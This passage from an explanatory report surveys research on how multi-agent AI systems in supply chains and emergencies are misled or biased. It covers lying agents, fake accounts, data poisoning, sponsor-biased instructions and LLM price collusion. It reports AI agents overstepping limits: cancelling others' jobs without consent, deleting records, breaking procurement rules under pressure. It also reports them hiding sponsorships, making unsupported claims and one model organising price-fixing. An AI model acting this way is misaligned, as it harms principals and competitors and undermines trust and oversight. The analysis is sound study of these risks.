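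*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) built teams of four agents for news, education, finance, healthcare and law, and tested 300 attacks on ten models. The agents could take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. In one type of attack, a single agent had instructions to produce false, inconsistent or nonsensical output. Averaged over the models, this attack succeeded in 44% of cases when a central agent assigned the work and in about 47% under two arrangements without a central agent. For individual models, the rate ranged from 20% to 70%.

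Pairs of agents that conspired did much worse, succeeding in between 3% and 13% of cases on average. Sometimes one conspirator carried out its half of the plan and the other failed, which lowered the score. In nearly all the unsuccessful cases, the teams went along with the task rather than refusing but failed to complete it, so a more capable team might have done more harm. In another test, an agent flagged a request to delete all the quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them. All ten models are now old, so these rates are not estimates for current ones.

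### Six bad agents, or one

The most optimistic result comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They connected seven agents in shapes such as a chain, a star and a network linking every pair. With six of the seven agents "malicious", the groups still solved 70% to 90% of the maths problems. Zheng and colleagues conclude that groups of language-model agents can often tolerate a larger share of faulty agents than the classical limit of one-third.

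But their malicious agents did not lie. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini, and answered as well as they could. Before any discussion, the agents got 63% to 71% of the maths answers right on average. If six of the seven had given wrong answers on purpose, the average could not have been above 14%. The researchers also used only ten questions per task, which they had picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones didn't. The experiment shows that a group can make good use of one strong member among several weaker ones, but it provides little evidence about whether dishonest agents can mislead a group.

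Zheng and colleagues then built a method in which each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. One version asks the agents how confident they are. Lee, Yun and colleagues tested this kind of self-reported confidence against an agent that repeated a weaker model's answers and claimed to be completely certain, so its answers beat everybody else's. With one such liar among seven agents who could all talk to each other, the strong agents' accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 78% to 0%.

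Lee and colleagues propose that each agent instead score its neighbours' answers itself, discard up to f of those that score worse than its own, and then revise its answer. This adapts the rule of throwing out extremes for use with text. In the same test, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 74% to 67%. In a harder test, four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol faced three liars, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with self-reported confidence and to 93% with the new method. These agents had solved every problem on their own, so even with the new method they would have done better to ignore the group.

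The two teams also measured different things. Zheng and colleagues' best results come from a second version of their method, which estimates an agent's confidence from activity inside its model. This version chose the right answer every time, even in a star-shaped network with a weak agent at the centre, but only 29% of the agents' own final answers in that network were correct. That matters a lot if each firm acts on its own agent's answer, though not if the group acts on one joint decision. Few firms would also let a competitor inspect the activity inside their models, even though a lying agent can't easily fake it.

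The results are compatible. Groups of language models can tolerate many weak members, but they can collapse if they believe what a liar says about its own reliability. Lee and colleagues' remedy depends on agents being able to judge an answer for themselves, and an agent can't check a forecast of next month's tomato sales until the month is over. They tested the remedy only on questions with a definite answer, with seven or nine agents, one kind of liar and networks that never changed.

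### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees hold only up to a certain number of bad members, so they depend on the group being able to count those members. If four of the seven forecasting agents run on one model that overestimates holiday demand by 50%, the group has four faulty members even though none of them lied. The median will then be one of the four bad forecasts.

When agents share a model, a small change in what they are told can cause this sort of failure. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes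 by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not all end up on one road. A freight company that wanted a quiet port to itself might get a similar result by spreading a rumour of congestion there, without compromising anybody's agent.

Varying what the agents see can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that shared one record and had eight jobs to complete. Groups using the Sol model completed 6 on average, and 7.25 when each agent also received a different number. Giving all nine the same number made the results worse. Haiku, a smaller model, chose the same option in every condition. Using models from several companies, the more obvious remedy, can't help against a false figure that all of them read.

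A dishonest firm can also join the group under several accounts. Lamport and colleagues assume that whoever receives a message knows who sent it, which isn't guaranteed in an open network. In the forecasting example, a liar with a second account can report 400 twice. Dropping one value from each end then gives 151.2 instead of 101.4. Signatures don't prevent this, because the firm can hold a valid key for each account. Extra accounts also defeated the uniform rule for sharing out scarce goods, and they take little effort to create where accounts are free. On Moltbook, the people behind the agents had dozens of agents each on average.

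Membership can change too. Without signed messages, a group of seven can tolerate two liars, but only one if an honest member goes offline. An honest agent may become dishonest if its model is replaced or a criminal takes it over. An attacker could also behave well for months before lying about something important. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, so nobody has a good measure of how well groups resist such attacks.

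For supply chains, the most serious gap in agreement methods is that they can't check facts only one member can observe. Seven agents can all estimate demand, but only the farm knows how many crates it has. If it confirms 500 when it has 300, even the best available method will only ensure that every honest member records 500. Averaging the farm's figure with the other agents' guesses would be a mistake, because it would also override the farm when it told the truth. The group needs outside evidence, such as a delivery count, or a rule that gives the farm no reason to lie.

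### When nobody is dishonest

A false figure also gets through more easily if no agent thinks it is responsible for checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams with no dishonest members. Either one agent or a team of nine was asked to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

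With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two versions of Claude Opus and 5 points or less for the other two models. But more capable models don't always do worse in teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

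Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. In the group, one agent managed the project and eight each wrote a part. These agents were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, and less likely to try to fix it when they noticed that it missed patients. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models. Among runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the advantage was 4 points. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker in the news task.

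There is better evidence for changing the team's design. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any agent's work, raised the average score in the sepsis task by 26 points. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. All the agents ran on Claude models, and teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

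The tomato chain has the same weakness. None of its agents is assigned to check whether a farm that size can grow 500 crates, so the farm can mislead the group without help.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents shared a goal, but in a supply chain each firm will probably want its own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve them all. The users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's appointments, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. None of these is a supply chain, though scheduling appointments at a full clinic is much like scheduling unloading slots at a warehouse.

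The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send each other messages. For the budget and the queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients seen in time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
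|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

For group orders, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Larger groups also had more idle agents. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

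Some agents behaved in ways that would look like sabotage if a rival's agent did the same. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per game, while Opus 5 agents never did. Games with such interference usually had better overall results, so a company that looked only at those results might not object. In the group orders, Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of games, as judged by Opus 5 itself from the transcripts. A firm whose agent receives a false claim or loses its delivery slot would have trouble telling whether a competitor had planned it.

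Many group orders failed for a simpler reason. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of games it paid before reading the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed games with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of these games, compared with 46% in reruns without it. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a coordinator, but someone has to write rules that they all follow.

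A single coordinating agent avoids many of these problems because every user shares all their information with it. Competing firms have good reasons not to share that much, and they would also have to trust whoever runs the agent. If it were dishonest, there would be no other agents for it to outvote.

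## Can the firm that supplies the agents bias them?

A firm that supplies AI agents can bias them towards itself or towards whoever pays it. Airlines biased their reservation software in the same way in the early 1980s, and in recent experiments most language models followed an instruction to favour a sponsor. But none of the sources cited here reports a vendor secretly biasing a company's purchasing agent, and much of the bias researchers have measured was probably unintended.

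### Serving several masters

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often come to control the regulators meant to restrain them. A favourable rule brings large gains to a few firms, which therefore lobby hard for it. The cost falls on many people who each lose too little to notice. In one test, Stigler found that American states in the early 1930s tended to set tighter weight limits for trucks where railways had more short-haul traffic to lose.

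Economists call this capture, and the word also fits an AI agent that is persistently biased towards someone other than its principal. In Stigler's account, an industry could offer politicians votes and campaign money. Neither is an incentive for software, so the influence usually has to go through the firm that builds or runs it.

That firm may have several paying customers with opposed interests. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this situation in *Common Agency* (1986), in which several parties each reward one agent for the choice they prefer. Suppose a vendor sells a purchasing agent to a supermarket chain and also collects a 2% commission from some suppliers. On a $5,000 order, the commission is $100. If the supermarket's contract is worth $200,000 to the vendor, which would lose it if the supermarket found out, steering the order pays whenever:

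commission > chance of discovery × value of the contract

Here that means any chance of discovery below 1 in 2,000. The vendor could also lose other customers in a scandal, and that risk would make it more careful. But its restraint still depends heavily on how easily customers can detect bias.

### The airlines that listed their own flights first

In the mid-1970s, several American airlines began putting computer terminals in travel agents' offices. Travel agents could use them to look up flights, fares and free seats, and to book and print tickets. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the business in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985). Each airline's system also listed other airlines' flights, because no airline flew everywhere and few travel agents had more than one system. Agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used American Airlines' system, and those with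 another 27% used United's.

The airlines that owned the systems ranked their own flights first. The court gives a hypothetical example in which United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to rivals' flights. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. The computer ranks Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30, so United's appears first. The screen still gave the true times, so an alert travel agent would not be fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a busy travel agent might never look at the next screen.

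Airlines that did not own reservation systems complained to Congress, as did travel agents. Congress asked the Justice Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, to investigate, and they began in 1982. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built its system to give its own flights preferential display. The Justice Department concluded that the owners were using their systems to weaken competition, but it did not sue. The Board's rules, which took effect in November 1984, banned biased displays and discriminatory booking fees and required owners to share the data their systems produced.

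GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how United and American then replaced their varied fees with uniform ones, which more than tripled the price for some airlines. Rivals alleged that the displays were still biased. The airlines also disagreed about how much the owners had gained. Consultants for 11 rival airlines estimated that extra ticket sales from owning the systems would earn United and American over $500 million each between 1978 and 1990. United put its own gain at about $41 million, all of it from before the rules. GAO found the evidence insufficient to settle the question.

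The Federal Register (1997) records another dispute, over a display change in the system United had created. By then a company called Galileo ran the system, and the change allegedly favoured United, one of Galileo's main owners. The government let most of the rules lapse in January 2004 but kept the ban on biased displays for a six-month transition.

These regulators could detect bias more easily than a company that buys AI agents today. A reservation system sorted flights by a fixed formula, so an inspector with access to the program could find the 30-minute penalty. In a language model, a preference may be spread across billions of numbers rather than written in a single line of code.

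### Where bias can enter an AI agent

Somebody could tilt a purchasing agent at any of these points:

- Training data, which the model's developer selects and outsiders can contaminate.
- Hidden instructions, which the vendor writes and the customer may never see.
- Ranking rules, which decide the order in which the agent reads its options.
- Paid placement, in which a seller pays for a better position or a recommendation.
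- Default suppliers, which the agent uses unless somebody tells it otherwise.
- Pressure from the principal's own staff, who can talk the agent out of a company rule.

### Preferences learned in training

Several companies that make AI models also sell cloud storage, messaging and similar services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own provider's services. They set 20 programming problems, each requiring an outside service that several companies offered. Ten of the models had ties to a company selling such services, and three did not. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose its own provider's products than the three independent models chose them.

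Six of the ten models favored their own provider by a statistically significant margin of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file program, the preference reached 39.2 points. An early choice could also become a default. In the strongest case, once an agent had used its own provider in the first file, that provider accounted for 90.3% of the choices in later files that had no technical need for it. A purchasing agent that behaved this way could lock a company into its first supplier even if no contract required it.

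This doesn't show that anybody told the models to favour their makers. A company's own manuals and code may simply be common in its model's training data. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), an earlier study of the same bias, found that each provider's market share explained only part of the pattern, so the way developers collect data and train their models probably matters too.

Models also have preferences among companies that have no connection with the models' developers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 preferred items from Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

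The researchers then compared pairs of items in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the model chose only one item from a pair, it chose the worse one a median of 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred website and the better one came from a website the model tended to avoid. With the websites reversed, the figure was 2%. Hiding the websites' names weakened the preference, and putting a preferred website's name on the same item made models choose it more often.

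A well-known brand can have a similar advantage. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) offered three models a choice of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands, with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher, or a price about 7% lower, to win half the time. Two bids for the same crate of tomatoes could easily differ by less than 7%, so a bias of this size could decide which one wins.

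An interested party could also deliberately create a preference in a model by planting examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one had trained on over 20 times as much text. The researchers didn't test whether so few documents could teach a model to prefer a supplier, which is a subtler change.

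Song and colleagues showed how such a preference can form. They trained models on pairs of better and worse choices. When one website usually offered the better item, the models learned to prefer the website itself. Balancing the pairs weakened an existing preference. A vendor that trains an agent on a customer's past purchases could therefore teach it to keep favouring past suppliers, even if a new one is better. The agent could also learn to favour a supplier that had won those purchases by paying kickbacks to an employee.

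### Hidden instructions and paid placement

A vendor can bias an agent towards a sponsor by adding a sentence to its instructions, without retraining the model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models help customers book flights. The instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

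Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Despite its low rate, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it suggested a sponsored flight in another test.

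*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. So the models could apparently compare the flights fairly but often didn't unless asked. Maier and colleagues also found that these measurements are easy to get wrong, when an error in their grading program at first produced a rate of 4.7%.

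In both experiments the researchers wrote the biased instruction, so the results show what a vendor could do. Tools that agents already use provide more direct evidence of paid placement. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) examined 101,363 open servers that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, the standard Flexport uses, and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%). The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not inspect servers that require a login, as a freight platform normally would.

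Of the 6,499 ads the researchers collected, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid where they led. When the researchers could tell who had inserted an ad, it was nearly always the server's operator. Somebody has to add a commission code on purpose, so the codes are better evidence of intent than a model's preference for Walmart. They don't prove that the operators changed their rankings, since some may only have added codes to results they would have shown anyway.

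Having a manager approve the agent's choice may not remove the influence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. They picked a sponsored book substantially more often when an AI system tried to persuade them than when the book only appeared prominently in search results. A purchasing agent that justifies its recommendation in writing could have a similar effect on the manager.

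### The order of the list and the language of the question

A platform can influence an agent without paying the agent's vendor or changing its instructions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows and randomly varied their positions, prices and labels. When the shopping agent was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top let the seller roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of about 17%.

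A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chance of selection. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a 10% chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A platform that wanted to help a favoured seller would therefore do better to label the seller's product as recommended than to disclose that it was an ad. Telling the agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced their position bias, which remained when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

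These are 2025 models, and their preferences can change quickly. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. Presumably nobody at Google meant to help sellers in the top row. But a platform that discovers such a preference and sells placement in the top row because of it is acting deliberately, much as the airlines did.

The language of a request can also affect which country's suppliers an agent recommends. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers. Over a connection in Tallinn, ChatGPT named an Estonian supplier in all six answers to the question in Estonian but in none of the six answers in English, although two of the English answers mentioned that the user was in Estonia. Tests in Norway, Germany and Turkey had results in the same direction.

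These results are preliminary because each test was run only six times, and the paper's author, Żatuchin, is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI. The effect did not appear for project management software, where ChatGPT named no local suppliers in any language. Żatuchin suggests that language matters more for products tied to national rules, such as tax. If so, a multinational that writes all its purchasing requests in English could miss local customs brokers or tax services without knowing it.

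### Pressure from the company's own staff

A company's own employees can bias its agent even if the vendor is neutral. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system. An employee needed toner cartridges, and an environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. Three suppliers without the relevant certificate charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week.

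When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and gave no other details, most models complied every time. Some complied much less often when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. A certified supplier cost at least $2,400 extra, so a buyer that only wanted to save money would take the risk. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents arrived late more often once there was a fine for it, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

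Deadlines had the strongest effect. In one condition, the instructions mentioned the regulation without phrasing it as a command and described the small, unlikely fine. When the employee said the order was urgent, no model complied with the regulation more than 9% of the time, and 10 of the 12 never did. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100% compliance, but no other model rose above 45%.

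An employee's plea affects one purchase, so it isn't capture in the usual sense. A manager's standing permission is closer to capture because it stays in the agent's instructions. When a manager gave blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of minimising costs also had a strong effect, even on some models that had otherwise followed the rule well.

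In 96% of the violations, the agents mentioned the regulation and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway, so a manager who read the explanation could have caught most of them. Asking an agent to double-check often made it switch to a certified supplier. Each combination had only 25 trials, and the simulated company had told the agent to value low cost and fast delivery. The exact rates are therefore less important than the finding that deadline pressure worked on every model, because purchasing departments face deadlines all the time.

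### Why a small bias is hard to see

An uncertified supplier is easy to spot on an invoice. A slight preference between two acceptable suppliers is much harder to find. Suppose two suppliers offer the same goods for 100.0 and 100.8, and the agent secretly treats the second supplier's bids as 1% lower than they are:

100.8 × 0.99 = 99.8

The second supplier now wins, and the buyer pays 0.8% too much. Suppose the buyer places 10,000 orders a year averaging $5,000, and the preference changes the winner of 2,000 of them, with the same 0.8% overpayment each time. The buyer loses $40 on each of those orders, or $80,000 a year. That is 0.16% of its $50 million spending, and ordinary price changes would easily hide it. The favoured supplier gains about $10 million in sales, so it could pay the vendor far more than the buyer loses.

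On any single order, the agent can justify choosing a bid that is 0.8% higher by citing reliability or delivery times, and that explanation may be true. The pattern appears only when someone compares many close contests and finds that one supplier keeps winning with the higher bid, so the company has to keep the losing bids. Mistakes can produce a similar record. When Allouah and colleagues offered agents otherwise identical products and made one 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it about a quarter of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 60% of the time. Newer models did better but still made mistakes.

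Random variation makes bias harder to detect. Żatuchin asked six software questions six times each, and the top recommendation changed between identical runs for four of the questions. Suppose a fair agent would choose each of two equal bids half the time, and a biased one chooses its favourite 55% of the time. By a standard statistical calculation, a company would have to repeat the choice nearly 800 times for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

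Even then, the company would not know whether anybody had intended the bias. Liang and Xu found much larger bargaining differences between providers, and those may also have been unplanned. Proof of intent would have to come from something other than the agent's choices, such as the vendor's instructions, its contracts with suppliers or a record of commissions. In the airline case, investigators had the owners' account of why they had built the systems.

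### One vendor for several competitors

A vendor that supplies several competitors could favour one of them, and its agents could also enable collusion, which is coordination between supposed competitors that harms customers or other third parties. Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistakes, as the routing experiment showed, and they might also settle on the same high prices. Competitors traditionally had to talk to each other to collude, but software may not need to.

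*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) showed that pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to cooperate. Two simple learning programs set prices for competing products. Each had access to the other's last price and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. They had no way to communicate, but they earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both prices rose again over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what holds a cartel together. With four sellers, they still earned 56% of the extra profit.

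These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice in a market that never changed, which would be impractical for any real company. Language models don't need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents compete in a similar market, and the agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected their prices. For example, agents charged less when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. A vendor could therefore raise prices across an industry with a harmless-looking sentence in the agents' instructions, perhaps without realising it.

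Later agents have also colluded openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised price-fixing among competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Amar's supply-chain agents made no detectable offers of side deals, but the rules of that game banned such deals. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models collusion between firms at different levels of a market. Its model relies on AI buyers' preference for products at the top of a list. A good position is worth 1.30 points to the buyer, while differences in quality and price are worth about 0.15. These numbers come from earlier experiments, so the model's conclusions would weaken if position influenced newer agents less.

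The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. In their 2020 working paper, margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software, in which case they rose by 28%, beginning about a year later. The delay is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The study can't show whether the two stations used the same vendor, or whether anyone intended the result.

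Intent matters because American and European competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, and high prices alone don't prove an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system had messaged travel agencies about a cap on discounts and then built the cap into the software. The EU's highest court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. The presumption didn't apply to agencies that had never seen the message.

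American courts have also distinguished between sharing a vendor and making an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the plaintiffs did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, did concern competitors' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using such data to set current rents and to train its models on private data only if it is at least 12 months old. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

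Most of these cases concern sellers, but competition law also applies to rival buyers who agree to hold down what they pay. Suppose three supermarkets buy tomatoes through agents from one vendor, and the vendor's system learns from all their negotiations. It could find that a farm usually accepts $7 a crate if nobody offers more, and have all three agents stop at $7, without the supermarkets ever speaking to each other. The farm would receive three low offers and couldn't tell whether each customer had bargained hard or the vendor had removed the competition between them.

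## What changes when the agents manage an emergency?

A false report can do more damage in an emergency than in ordinary trade, because the people who receive it have less time to check it and often can't undo a mistake. In 2026, emergency services mainly use AI to transcribe, summarise and sort calls. Human dispatchers still decide where to send help, which limits what a misled AI system can do. As far as the accounts show, the attacks and distorted data described below did not involve AI agents, so they are better evidence of what interested parties want than of how well agents would resist manipulation.

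### What emergency services use now

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 emergency call centres in the United States were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only considering AI as well as those that rely on it every day. The 740 emergency communications professionals who answered the survey wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

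New Orleans uses AI to screen a narrow set of 911 calls. In August 2026 a newspaper reported that the city would have AI answer 911 calls instead of people, but it later corrected the story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). OPCD, the agency that runs the service, explains in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) that the AI takes a call only if all the operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of an already reported car crash. The AI then asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. If the answer is anything but yes, the call goes back into the queue for a human. Callers who answer yes can hang up, unless they were in the crash or have new information.

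A prankster could do little harm under this design. Someone who invented a crash could make nearby callers answer an extra question, but a caller reporting a heart attack would still reach a person. An honest mistake seems more likely. If a second crash happened 100 metres from the first, a witness might answer yes to the extra question and hang up.

Other services use AI for less urgent calls, or to prepare information for people. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (Ankeney, 2026) describes Ashley, an AI agent that will answer the police non-emergency line in Boulder, Colorado. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists software in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that alerts supervisors when it detects certain keywords in a call. It also describes wildfire sensors that can notify call-takers directly, so some reports now come from machines.

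An official in El Paso, Texas, said that a person would read an AI summary of a problem and then assign resources (*AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says*, Route Fifty, 2025). He expected work that took 15 or 20 minutes to take less than five. But like the supermarket manager who approves a finished delivery plan, a dispatcher who relies on the summary may have no reason to doubt a false detail in it.

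The public record of these systems is probably incomplete. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) describes how Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical calls for more than two years without telling the public.

The evidence cited here on evacuation and relief logistics comes from proposals and simulations, although agencies may be using tools these sources don't cover. Ko and colleagues, for example, imagine robots from separate agencies coordinating a disaster response in real time. AI agents in such a system would have far more authority than an AI that summarizes calls.

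### Who gains from a false report

Officials and armed groups distort emergency data such as hunger surveys, making a crisis look either better or worse than it is. Aid agencies grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, whose most severe phase is famine. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, reports that survey questionnaires need approval from the Houthi movement, which controls much of the country and interferes in choosing the survey teams. People there often give coached answers.

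In Sana'a, data collectors said local authorities had told them not to record any annual income above 50,000 rials, or about $85. Analysts dropped the income figures because they considered them too skewed, according to the Sana'a Center. Making people look poorer can bring in more aid. But a Reuters investigation by Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024) found governments and rebels obstructing the IPC to avoid a declaration of famine, which would embarrass whoever is in charge. The Feinstein International Center, which studied six countries, found that aid agencies, donors and local leaders can also influence the results for political reasons.

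Contractors can gain by overstating what they can deliver. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) mentions firms that use shell companies to create "paper capacity" when competing for public contracts. Criminals want ransoms or data to sell. A prankster may only want to cause a commotion, and a hostile state might want to keep ambulances away from the site of an attack.

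Emergencies also weaken the protections that businesses have against such people. Suppose a flood has cut off several towns, and an agent is sending trucks of drinking water and generators. Someone texts from an unknown number that a bridge is closed. The supermarket in the tomato example could usually wait a few hours for confirmation, but the towns may need water now. The supermarket could also refuse to deal with strangers, but an emergency service can't, because a stranger may be the only person who has seen a broken bridge or a fire.

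Interested parties also have less financial reason to be honest in an emergency. A shop that over-orders tomatoes normally has to pay for them, which limits how much it exaggerates. Relief agencies don't sell water to the highest bidder, because the richest town would get it instead of the one that needs it most, so a town loses very little by exaggerating. The harm is also harder to repair, since a refund can make up for most commercial losses but not for the death of a patient waiting for an ambulance.

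### Sharing out relief when claims are free

During the COVID-19 pandemic, an American non-profit called GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and distributed its supplies according to the needs that hospitals and clinics reported. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani cite this case in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), along with a government audit that raised concerns that states had requested more supplies than they needed. The paper then works out how a planner should divide relief when recipients may lie about their needs.

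In their model, a planner with a fixed stock visits recipients one after another. The planner knows roughly how much each is likely to need, but only the recipient knows the true figure. Before each recipient makes a request, the planner announces how it will respond to every possible request. The planner can't take supplies back, so whatever one recipient gets is unavailable to the next. Each recipient wants as much as it needs but no more, because surplus is a burden.

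The simplest rule under which towns can't gain by misreporting is a cap on what each town can get. The cap removes the reward for exaggerating, as the uniform rule does for scarce stock, but here the planner has to set each town's cap before hearing from later towns.

Salamat and colleagues prove that, with two recipients, a cap is the best truthful rule if surplus is only a small burden to the first. Otherwise, the planner may do better by offering only certain amounts. Suppose a town can get either 10 generators or 20, and the rule gives it whichever suits its reported need better. The town should prefer the larger amount if its need is above this level:

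cut-off = (smaller amount + α × larger amount) ÷ (1 + α)

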